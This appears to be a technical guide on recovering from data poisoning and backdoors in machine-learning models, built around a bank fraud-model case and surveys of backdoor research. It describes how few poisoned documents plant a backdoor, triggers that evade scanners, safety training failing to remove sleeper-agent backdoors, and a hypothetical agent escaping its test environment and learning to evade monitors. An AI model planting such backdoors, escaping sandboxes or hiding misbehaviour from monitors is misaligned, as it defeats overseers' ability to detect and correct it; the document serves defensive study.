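Gaperon is a family of language models whose developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors. In one, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to see when the switch began. The probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender looking there for signs of French would have found none. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes related work in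 which such triggers used the model's ordinary language components instead of a separate circuit, so removing those components would probably damage the model's French.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

A team that cleans training data needs to know how much poisoned data it can miss without leaving the model compromised. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question at the time, run by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

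The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of each model's output, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents were not enough. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. In fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how well the attack worked.

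The success of a clean-up therefore depends more on how many poisoned documents remain than on what share the team has removed. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the team removes 750, the remaining 250 could be enough to plant the backdoor again in the next training run. If the attacker plants only 250 and the team removes 150, the remaining 100 would probably be too few. The team rarely knows how many documents were planted, so it usually can't tell whether enough remain to restore the backdoor.

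The figure of 250 is not a general safety limit. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so an attack that makes an agent misuse its tools in particular circumstances may need more examples. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### Where to look

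An attacker's influence can remain in at least six places, and some of them feed others.

| Place | How to find the residue | How to remove it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Trace them to accounts or sources, then look for similar ones | Delete them from the data, its copies and the test sets | Retrain, and test on cases that outsiders couldn't label |
| Weights | Compare versions, scan for triggers | Replace or repair the model | Repeat the known attack and variations on it |
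| Fine-tuned descendants | Follow the registry's records of parent models | Rebuild from a clean parent | Run the parent's tests on each descendant |
| Retrieval index | Look up the documents behind the bad answers | Delete the documents, then rebuild the index | Repeat the queries and read what the system retrieves |
| An agent's memory | List the notes it wrote after the first malicious message | Restore an earlier copy and add back checked notes | Run old tasks in isolation and read any new notes |
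| Cached outputs | Search by model version | Delete them or recompute them with a clean model | Confirm that no training set includes the old ones |

The team should delete every training record that came from an account the fraudsters used, including replies that look true. The fraudsters may have sent some true replies as cover, and the bank loses very little by discarding them. The team should do the same with the test sets, because false labels there make a poisoned model look more accurate than it is.

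A retrieval index stores passages as embeddings, lists of numbers that let the system find text with a similar meaning. If the team deletes a planted document from the company's files, its passages may stay in the index. If the team deletes only the passages, the next routine update may read the document and add them again. CoSAI therefore recommends removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings. Rebuilding the index from a list of approved documents is also safer than searching it for bad ones. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which planted entries came up only when a query contained the attacker's trigger, so a hundred ordinary queries could easily miss them.

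Order also matters when cleaning an agent's memory. Suppose the message that deceived the mail assistant also led it to save a note such as "send copies of contracts to this address". If the team erases the note but leaves the message in the mailbox, the assistant may read the message again and write a new note. The team should remove the message first, then restore the memory from a copy saved before the message arrived. Searching the memory for the attacker's wording isn't enough, because agents often save a paraphrased summary, which may not mention its source.

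Descendants are models fine-tuned from the suspect model or trained on its answers. Further training may not remove the attacker's influence. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived fine-tuning for a new task. They also cite a case in which a smaller "student" model learned to steal data by training on records its "teacher" had collected in a poisoned environment. Provenance records that identify each model's parent make descendants easy to list. Without them, the team has to ask every department what it built and may never hear about copies that customers have made.

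Cached outputs matter for the same reason. Companies save a language model's answers to reduce costs and may later use them to train a cheaper model. If each saved answer is labeled with the model version that produced it, the team can find every answer from a suspect version in a single search.

### Repairing a suspect model

Records, documents and notes can at least be deleted. For the weights, a team has five options.

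| Option | What the team needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and retrain | Clean data and a clean starting point | The removed records have no influence | Cost, and any poison the team missed comes back |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Some clean data | No need to know the trigger | May suppress the behaviour without removing it |
| Unlearn selected records | A list of the poisoned records | Much less computing than retraining | Unreliable against poisoning |
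| Edit or prune | The weights, and knowledge of which parts cause the behaviour | Can leave the rest of the model alone | May miss the cause or damage normal abilities |
| Add filters | Knowledge of the trigger or the harmful action | Quick, and possible with a rented model | The model keeps the behaviour |

**Fine-tuning on clean data.** The best-known study, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), reported that language models with deliberately planted backdoors could keep them through standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to provoke by accident and the model look safer than it was.

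Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the work with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary training in helpful behaviour failed to remove the backdoor from some of the 70-billion-parameter models, but training them to talk like pirates seemed to work. When the researchers then trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In one of the smaller models neither remedy worked, even with extreme settings. This is weak evidence against the idea that backdoors are harder to remove from large models, though other replications suggest that they are. A defender can't rely on model size to predict how hard removal will be, because the outcome also varied with how the researchers had installed the backdoor.

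Continued training on clean text seems to remove backdoors slowly, if at all. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights for at least 1,700 further steps without poison, and its language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, although all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly before the clean training.

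Huang and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger of their own, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. The agents in the test were built from a model with 8 billion weights and had backdoors that made them delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money.

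In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor instead. The second step removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 follow-up runs, the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. Backdoors were harder to remove when two to four were installed at once. The first step then erased only about 36 per cent, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

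These are the most encouraging results for a team that can't retrain, but they all come from one small model and from backdoors not designed to resist removal. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the middle layers of a model that behaved normally again. The bigger problem is that a defender who used the method on a real attack would not know whether it had worked. The researchers knew that five of their 40 runs had failed only because they had planted the triggers themselves.

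**Unlearning selected records.** Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records. Most research on them concerns privacy, but they can also be applied to poisoning if the team has a list of the bad records. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions. They poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the training data of an image classifier and of GPT-2, a small and old language model. They then gave each method the complete list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training.

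No method matched retraining against every type of attack. When the poisoned data had only lowered the image classifier's accuracy, continued training on the clean records raised it from about 82 to 88 per cent, close to the 89 per cent of a retrained model. The same method typically failed when the attack targeted particular inputs, even though overall accuracy looked normal.

A common way to check unlearning is to test whether the model still responds to the deleted records as if it had been trained on them, and most of the methods did well on that test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test, in which they added random noise to some records before training and measured whether the model still reacted to that exact noise after unlearning. The model still reacted to it after every method. They attribute this to poisoned records moving a model further than ordinary data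 does, and in a direction that training on clean data does not reverse, but they tested this explanation only on much simpler models.

*MUBox* (2025) ran a test closer to the bank's case, since one of its attacks flipped the labels of training images much as the fraudsters mislabelled payments. The results varied with the attack and its size. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

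In practice, teams usually have only part of the list. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved a method that weakens only the weights most important to the listed records. The new version removed poison more effectively when given a partial list, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. A loss of that size may be acceptable in an image classifier, but at a bank that scores a million payments a day it could mean thousands of additional mistakes.

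**Editing and pruning.** Pruning deletes parts of a network, and editing changes them. Both require the team to find the parts that cause the behaviour, which are not always the parts that react to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* studied the Gaperon backdoors with sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal state into separate features. Some features reliably detected the trigger, but changing them had no useful effect on what the model did. The features that gave the most control were in the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. A team that deletes the features that detect the trigger may therefore lose a way to detect it and leave the backdoor working.

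Removing a model's response to the planted trigger word isn't enough either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

**Adding filters.** For the same reason, a filter that blocks only the known trigger is easy to get around. Participants in ANSSI's crisis exercise also said the trigger is often hard to identify precisely. A filter on actions is stronger because it doesn't depend on the trigger. If a payment agent can't send money to a new recipient without a person's approval, it matters less which phrase triggers an attempt. This is still containment, since the behaviour stays in the model and returns if someone removes the filter or copies the weights.

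### Scanning for a hidden trigger

A team that suspects a backdoor but has no example of it can try a scanner. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It depends on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and works in four steps:

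1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
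4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a group of 12 Llama models, it found 83 per cent of the backdoors, compared with 77 and 42 per cent for two scanners that other researchers published in 2025.

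Most failures occurred because the scanner didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the top ten. But the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker who knows this can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and the researchers acknowledge they didn't test against such an attacker.

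The last step also limits what the scanner can find, because it needs a separate scoring method for each kind of bad behaviour. The researchers wrote only two, one for fixed sentences and one for insecure code. Detecting an agent that quietly sends files to a stranger would require a third. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could still be around 20 per cent.

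Even a good scan leaves considerable doubt about a model the team already has reason to suspect. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a fixed-sentence backdoor. The scanner misses 5 out of 41 of these, or about 12 per cent. After a clean result, the chance is still about 11 per cent, and the chance of other kinds of backdoor has barely changed.

### Why a passed test does not prove that no trigger exists

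If the mail assistant fails on a known message 2 per cent of the time, repeating the test enough times will almost certainly reveal the failure. Repetition doesn't help with an unknown trigger, because a model can answer a million ordinary prompts correctly and still misbehave every time it sees the trigger phrase. Trying every possible phrase would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about a million years to try them all.

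Many backdoors respond to something other than a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that need several words to appear together, and others that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also spread the trigger over a conversation or make fine-tuning itself the trigger. With a fine-tuning trigger, a downloaded model could pass every test and become dangerous only after the customer fine-tunes it, so the customer has to test it again afterwards.

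Tools for finding backdoor triggers are at an early stage. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that changing and feature-based triggers remain hard to detect. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports methods that recovered meaning-based triggers, such as a particular year, from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports more success at finding phrases related to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, its method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator could start from such a list, but testing only those phrases would have missed the backdoor.

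The bank's model has a similar weakness. Its "trigger" is a type of payment, and the ML team found it because fraudsters had already used it and cardholders had complained. The fraudsters may also have taught the model to ignore a second type that they haven't used yet, which wouldn't appear in any collection of confirmed frauds.

### Is retraining the only real eradication?

These difficulties suggest a strict rule, that only retraining from verified data removes an attacker's influence from a model. The argument for it has four premises:

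1. If the attacker influenced neither a model's starting weights nor its training data and code, the model can't have learned anything from the attacker.
2. Every other remedy starts from weights that the attacker did influence, and none reliably removes all of that influence.
3. No available test can show that the influence has gone.
4. The team can verify the data on which it retrains.

The premise about a clean history is almost true by definition, but a company can easily fail to meet it without noticing. A company that downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it again on perfect data hasn't retrained in this sense, because it is still using the attacker's weights. The same applies if its "clean" data includes answers written by the suspect model.

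The experiments on fine-tuning and unlearning support the claim that other remedies are unreliable. Many of Huang and colleagues' repairs did work, but a defender can't tell which ones. The claim therefore depends heavily on the premise that tests can't show whether a repair worked, and that premise currently looks sound.

Verifying the data is the weak point. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 per cent of the training data and then retrained without the manipulated records they had identified. The harmful effects came back even when they had identified 80 per cent of those records. Schoepf and Foster likewise say that triggers return if unidentified poison stays in the data. Data therefore counts as verified only if the team has positive reasons to trust it, and deleting the records known to be bad is not enough. A bank can meet that standard for its payment records,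 but it is hardly achievable for text from millions of websites.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* also reports a result that contradicts the strict rule. An unlearning method removed one common type of backdoor even though the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the manipulated records. When many manipulated records remain unidentified, unlearning can therefore sometimes work better than retraining, because it weakens the backdoor behaviour, whereas a retrained model learns it again from the records left in the data.

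The usual objection to the rule is that retraining a leading language model takes months and a great deal of money, and a company with thousands of customers can't switch the model off in the meantime. This is a good reason to choose another remedy, but it doesn't make that remedy more effective. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model and adds filters can tell its customers that it has reduced the risk, but not that it has removed the backdoor. The objection hardly applies to the bank, which retrains its model every week anyway.

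Organisations seldom need certainty that everything the attacker left is gone. ANSSI accepts that some footholds may remain if defenders can detect and stop an attacker who uses them. By that standard, a repaired model may be good enough to summarise public documents, where a hidden behaviour could do little damage, but not to approve payments on its own. Some unlearning methods also come with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the records listed for removal.

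The rule is also too narrow. Restoring a version of the model from before the attack removes the attacker's influence without retraining, because the attacker had no part in that version's history. This is why it was worth the bank spending four days to find out that the poisoning began in week 5.

### What the bank has to remove

The bank doesn't try to repair versions 5 to 10 by unlearning, because the results would be uncertain and it has clean versions and can retrain cheaply. Suppose the bank has a second model that sets customers' card limits partly from their past fraud scores, and that it last retrained this model in week 9.

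| What remains | Amount | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model versions | 6 | Withdraws their signatures, keeps sealed copies as evidence |
| False confirmations used in training | About 1,200 | Removes them with all other replies from the linked accounts |
| False confirmations not yet used | About 200 from week 10, and any in the separate store | Keeps them out of training |
| Scores for the affected type of payment | 168,000 by the end of week 10 | Recomputes them with version 4 |
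| Card-limit model | 1 | Retrains it on the recomputed scores |
| Reference data for adaptive monitoring | 6 weeks | Replaces it with the period that analysts checked |

Version 10 stays in service behind the fixed rules and the review desk until its replacement is ready, so the bank withdraws its signature last. Each extra week adds 28,000 scores to recompute. Recomputing them is a small job, since 168,000 scores take the model about four hours at its normal rate.

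The bank is most likely to overlook the card-limit model, because it belongs to a different department and never received false feedback. The model was trained on scores that made some risky accounts look safe, so it may have raised their limits. After retraining it, the bank should compare the old and new limits and review the accounts with the largest differences. The poisoned scores also affected the monitoring system, which adapted to them over six weeks and could treat a healthy model as abnormal.

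Deletion can't restore the honest replies that the blind spot kept the bank from collecting. The bank's fraud analysts could instead label a sample of the affected payments by hand.

The data engineer checks the clean-up by running version 10 through the retraining test that confirmed the cause in version 5. The benchmark is version 4, which flagged 371 of the 400 confirmed frauds. A result near 371 would mean that the SOC has found nearly all the accounts that mattered for this type of payment. If version 10 flags only 350, something is still wrong, possibly because of the missing honest replies. The engineer can add the analysts' labels and run the test again. If the figure doesn't recover, the SOC should search the feedback store again for accounts it missed.

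## Rebuilding and returning to service

Five days after the discovery, the bank knows that version 4 of its fraud model is clean, but version 10 is still scoring payments. Deleting the false confirmations did not fix version 10, so the bank has to restore an earlier version or train a new one, test it, and put it into service without letting the fraudsters poison it again.

### What reconstruction covers

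ANSSI defines reconstruction as a support activity that supplies the IT resources needed to return a system to a secure, working condition. It begins during containment, so the bank can start before the investigation ends. On the second day, an engineer can check whether the current servers still load old versions of the model, even though nobody knows yet which version the bank will want.

In its guide to preparing for remediation, ANSSI points out that moving backup data from tape to disk is only the first step in reconstruction, because systems, configuration files and network equipment also have to return to production. The bank can copy version 4 of the model out of the registry in a minute, but it still needs the code that turns a payment record into the model's inputs and the score above which the payment software stops a payment.

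Business continuity means keeping essential work going while the system is damaged, as the bank does with its fixed rules and review desk. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, a CISA expert calls the aim a "minimum viable set of operations". Continuity plans can mislead a team after an attack because, ANSSI warns, most of them don't allow for an attacker who is still active. Under a plan written for a fire, the bank would restore its most recent model, which in this case is the worst one.

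How much rebuilding matters depends on what the attacker did. After sabotage, the organisation has no service until it rebuilds, so rebuilding is a main goal. The bank would be in this position if an attacker deleted its registry and training data. After espionage, everything still works, and defenders rebuild mainly to get machines and accounts they can trust. If a thief copied the weights, for example, the bank could keep its model. Poisoning falls in between, because the fraud model never stopped but the bank can't rely on some of its scores, so the main job is to replace the model.

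### ANSSI's three scenarios, applied to a model

A crisis unit rarely has time to rebuild everything well. ANSSI describes three standard scenarios that trade speed against security, and says organisations often go through them one after another.

| Scenario | What the organisation rebuilds | Risk that remains | Closest choice for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore vital services fast | A minimal trusted core and the critical service | New incidents everywhere else | Roll back to the last clean version and stop it learning |
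| Take back control | The whole trusted core; elsewhere, it fixes only the weaknesses the attacker used | Later break-ins outside the core | Retrain on cleaned data and close the attacker's route |
| Rebuild for lasting control | The core, then every other sector in turn | Some compromised user machines, after a longer and costlier project | Redesign how data reaches the model |

The last column is an interpretation, since ANSSI had networks in mind. A rollback is fast, but it leaves the original weakness in place. If the bank installed version 4 and let the feedback form supply training data again, the fraudsters could recreate the blind spot within a few weeks. ANSSI has seen victims stop after the fast scenario, and notes that repeated incidents can quickly cost more than thorough remediation.

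Retraining on cleaned data gives the bank an up-to-date model, and the checks the bank adds will stop a repeat of the same attack. Another group could still attack another way, such as through older accounts.

A redesigned system would no longer send every customer's reply straight into training. For example, the bank could hold back replies from accounts less than 60 days old until fraud claims have had time to arrive. These accounts normally send only 1.5 per cent of the feedback, so the delay would affect little of it. Fraudsters can open accounts and wait out the 60 days, so the bank should also limit how far any small group of accounts can change the training data.

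Some designs also reduce the amount of retraining after an attack. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of poisoned text summarisers, includes one called SISA in its comparisons, splitting the training data into ten parts and training a separate model on each. After an attack, the team has to retrain only the models whose part contained poison. This works well if one supplier delivered bad data and all of it went into one part. It would hardly help the bank if the 35 fraudulent accounts were scattered at random, because the chance that a given part contained none of them would be 0.9 to the power 35, or about 2.5 per cent. The bank would probably have to retrain all ten models.

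### How many versions to keep

The bank has a clean version to go back to only because its registry keeps eight.

| Versions kept | In the registry at the end of week 10 | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 to 10 | 3 and 4 |
| 7 | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 to 10 | None |
| 5 | 6 to 10 | None |

The general rule follows from counting the poisoned versions. If D is the dwell time in days and r is the number of days between versions, an attack spoils D/r versions, rounded up. The registry has to hold at least one more than that:

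n ≥ ⌈D/r⌉ + 1

For the bank, D is 42 and r is 7, so n must be at least 7. The registry must cover a period longer than the dwell time. Six weekly versions cover exactly 42 days, which isn't enough, and eight cover 56. If automatic deletions continue after the day of discovery, the extra days also count towards D.

Records of past break-ins give some idea of how long the next attack's dwell time might be. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, carried out in 2025. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some attackers who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400. With weekly retraining, the bank would need to keep 3, 19 and nearly 60 versions, respectively, to cover these dwell times. The figures come from network intrusions, so they are only a rough guide to poisoning,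 which may be harder to notice. As with log retention, the bank should plan for slow discoveries rather than typical ones.

Storage is seldom a good reason to keep fewer versions. If the bank's model takes up 500 megabytes, 60 versions need 30 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A language model with 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes, so 60 versions need about 1.6 terabytes. An organisation with much larger models can delete all but every fourth of its older versions. If it has deleted the last clean version, it has to go back at most three versions further.

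The bank should write its rule in days rather than versions. Under an eight-version rule, a team that switched from weekly to daily retraining would cut its protection from 56 days to 8, perhaps without noticing.

The old versions also need protection from the attacker. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete backups so that victims can't recover, and recommends storage that nobody can alter and backup systems kept separate from the company's main user directory. An intruder with access to the bank's pipeline could start eight training runs, and the registry would then remove the clean versions automatically, even if the intruder had no permission to delete anything.

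### What a rebuild needs besides the weights

To restore version 4 or train a successor, the bank needs the file of weights and everything in this table.

| What the bank keeps | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Code that prepares payment records | Giving version 4 the inputs it expects |
| Software packages, in the versions used | Loading the model on current servers |
| Score thresholds | Deciding which payments to stop |
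| Feedback, with the account behind each reply | Removing the fraudsters' replies before retraining |
| Training settings and random seeds | Repeating the training closely enough to compare results |
| Test cases labelled by analysts | Judging the rebuilt model |

For an agent, the list also includes the system prompt, tool permissions, retrieval index and saved memory. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's workshop on AI incidents stressed the need for detailed records of models, data sources, infrastructure, identities and outside dependencies.

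Recovery can require more stored data after federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes an earlier recovery method that needs stored copies of the shared model and the participants' updates from every round of training. A later method saves memory by storing only some of these copies. An organisation that kept only the final weights could not use either method.

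Different retention periods can also prevent a rebuild. If the bank kept model versions for 400 days but the link between feedback and accounts for only 180, it could restore a year-old version but couldn't clean all the feedback that came after it. Keeping the link longer increases the privacy risk, so the bank may reasonably accept an older model in the rare case of a very long attack.

A backup that nobody has restored may not work. SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* argues that a successful backup job is little proof that recovery will succeed. Better evidence is a record of which copy passed a security scan, where the team tested it and what the integrity checks found. Once a quarter, the bank could load an old version of its model on an isolated server and have it score a full day's payments. This would reveal problems such as a missing software package before the bank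 has to recover from an attack.

### The cost of rolling back and of retraining

The bank has three ways to replace version 10. It can put version 4 into service as it is, start from version 4 and repeat the later weekly updates without the fraudsters' replies, or train a new model from scratch on all its clean data.

*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the second method as the ideal for judging other repairs. The team restores the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeats the later training with clean data, which takes longer the more training there is to repeat. If each weekly update at the bank takes two hours, repeating six takes 12 hours. Training from scratch on two years of weekly data would take 208 hours, or nearly nine days. The time saved depends on when the attack began. If the fraudsters had been active since the model's first week,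 the bank would have to repeat all the training.

The team numbers the repaired model 12 because it is due to enter service in week 12. Its training data includes the fraud analysts' hand-made labels. The team then tests the candidates on the 400 frauds of the affected type and on 1,000 recent frauds of other types.

| Model | Affected type flagged, of 400 | Other types flagged, of 1,000 | Ready for testing |
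|---|---|---|---|
| Version 10 | 248 | 905 | In service |
| Version 4 | 371 | 861 | Day 5 |
| Version 12 | 369 | 903 | Day 7 |

Version 4 misses 44 more of the other frauds than version 10, because its training data doesn't include recent habits. Version 12 does nearly as well on each test as the better of those two versions, but takes the bank two more days. The bank chooses version 12 and keeps version 4 loaded as a fallback, in case the SOC later finds fraudulent accounts that it had missed.

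The price of retraining could determine whether a large language model is retrained after an attack. Nobody seems to have published what it cost to retrain a model after a real attack. Participants in ANSSI's crisis exercise considered the cost high enough to justify temporary substitutes, but gave no figures.

The cost of retraining can be roughly estimated from the computation required, which is about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the job takes about 14,000 processor-hours and costs about $42,000. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, costs 100 times as much, or $4.2 million, and occupies 1,000 processors for about two months. Staff, testing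 and failed runs add to both figures. By comparison, a rollback takes an engineer a few hours, plus testing.

Cleaning a suspect model avoids most of this expense but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight cleaning methods to image classifiers that had been trained on almost no poisoned data and had no working backdoor. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. A team that cleans a model on suspicion alone may therefore make a sound model less accurate.

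### Conditions for going back into service

Once version 12 has passed its tests, the staff at the review desk will want to go back to their usual jobs, and the bank will be tempted to switch over the same afternoon. It is easier to resist if the conditions for a restart are already in writing. The joint US guidance of October 2026 includes a recovery practice for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and most of it also suits the bank. The list below adapts the account in National Law Review and adds a gradual switch:

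1. Every component comes from a verified baseline, a copy whose signature and history the team has checked. The guidance mentions weights, container images, tool settings and the software that runs the agent.
2. The team has fixed or reported the weaknesses that the incident exposed, and has shown that the new controls would have caught it.
3. Monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
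4. The new model takes over in stages, and the team can go back at each one.
5. A named person accepts the remaining risk in writing.

**Replaying the incident.** The 400 frauds test only the model. To test the pipeline, the bank takes its sealed copies of the 1,200 false confirmations, mixes them with ordinary replies and sends them through the new feedback checks in an isolated system, one week at a time. If an alarm goes off on the first week's data, the checks would have cut the six-week attack to about one week. The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends that companies using other firms' agents replay the incident through their own monitors and review every permission before they switch an agent back on. This is sensible because a supplier may have fixed the agent without knowing whether the customer would notice if the fault returned.

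A replay tests only the attack that has already happened, so the bank should vary it, for example by spreading the false replies over 350 accounts or using accounts more than 60 days old. If the system is an agent, the team has to run each replay many times.

The bank moves traffic to version 12 in stages, beginning with shadow mode, in which version 12 scores every payment but only the existing system's decisions count. In one day, the team can compare scores on all 4,000 payments of the affected type without risk to customers. Version 12 then takes over for 1 per cent of customers, followed by 10, 50 and 100 per cent. The bank sends all of a customer's payments to the same model because, if each payment went to a random model, a fraudster could keep trying until the weaker one let a payment through.

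The early stages are good at revealing honest payments that the model wrongly stops. Suppose the model usually stops 1 per cent of payments wrongly, and version 12 stops 1.2 per cent. At the first stage, with 10,000 payments a day, version 12 would wrongly stop 120 instead of 100, which could be chance. At the second, with 100,000 a day, it would wrongly stop 1,200 instead of 1,000, which is very unlikely to be chance. Missed fraud takes weeks to appear, so a quiet week at 10 per cent doesn't show that version 12 catches enough fraud. The bank has to rely on the analysts' test cases for that.

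ANSSI recommends fixed points during a restart at which someone decides whether to continue. It also lists common causes of failed restarts, including circular dependencies. For example, the fraud model might use each customer's card limit as an input, while the card-limit model uses past fraud scores. Neither can then supply clean inputs to the other until someone breaks the circle. The bank does this by using the limits from week 4 for both repairs.

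The crisis period also produces skewed training data. In ten days, the review desk makes about 12,000 decisions on payments of the affected type. These decisions are valuable labels, but they cover only the largest payments, so a model trained on them without correction could misclassify small ones.

**Accepting the remaining risk.** The Vanguard USA reports that under the October guidance, runs should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. At the bank, the executive responsible for card payments signs a one-page statement acknowledging that the SOC may have missed some accounts and that the model may have a second blind spot. The statement also sets a date for reviewing the decision. Without a named signatory, each department could assume that another had accepted the risk.

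### Recovery that doesn't teach a model to hide the fault

Restarting requires more care if an agent misbehaved during its own training, because the recovery then involves further training. The October guidance calls for "training-safe recovery", which, according to National Law Review, means recovery that doesn't reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

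Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment, finds the answers to its task on another machine and gets a high score. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so a developer who resumes the run keeps a model that has already become a little more likely to break out. The developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the episode, remove the episode from the training data and fix the flaw that let the agent out.

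The other danger comes from penalising the agent in training whenever a monitor catches it breaking its limits. The agent can avoid the penalty by staying within those limits or by breaking them in ways the monitor misses, and training rewards both equally. Alerts would then become rarer even if the agent broke its limits just as often, much as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only for tests.

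The bank has a milder version of the same problem. If it trained version 12 on the 400 frauds it uses as a test, the model could pass by learning those particular cases, and the bank would lose its best way to check whether the blind spot was gone.

### Leaving the exceptional phase

ANSSI considers remediation complete when the organisation has met all its strategic objectives, which may be long after the crisis unit has disbanded. After a destructive attack, essential services can take weeks or months to return, and a full rebuild often takes more than a year. The bank disbands its crisis unit at the end of week 12, when version 12 handles all payments. Remediation continues until week 16, when the model is due to learn from customers again.

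The weeks in between are risky because the organisation may abandon the remediation halfway and return to its old habits. ANSSI observes that the repair teams still have much to do while everyone else has gone back to normal work. The new security practices slow down administrators who haven't yet got used to them, and the memory of the damage soon fades.

A short list of unfinished business makes this less likely, provided that each item has an owner and a condition for ending it. At the end of week 12, the bank's list could look like this:

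| Measure still in force | Owner | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback form cut off from training | Data engineer | When the new checks pass the replay test |
| Block on registry deletions | Model owner | When a retention rule in days is in place |
| Review desk for the affected payments | Head of card payments | By the middle of week 13, if version 12 is stable |
| Closer watch on new accounts | SOC | Two months after feedback returns to training |

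If the new feedback checks aren't ready by week 16, senior management should have to approve a new date, and the ML team shouldn't be able to reconnect the form on its own.

### What a useful review records

ANSSI advises collecting feedback while the work is under way, because many of the people involved are outside specialists who will soon be unavailable. This feedback should lead to a security action plan. The October guidance also calls for an after-action report.

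The most useful part is often a set of dates, because the gaps between them show where the organisation lost time.

| What the bank measures | Result | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign to discovery | Nearly 6 weeks | Sorts replies by account age every week |
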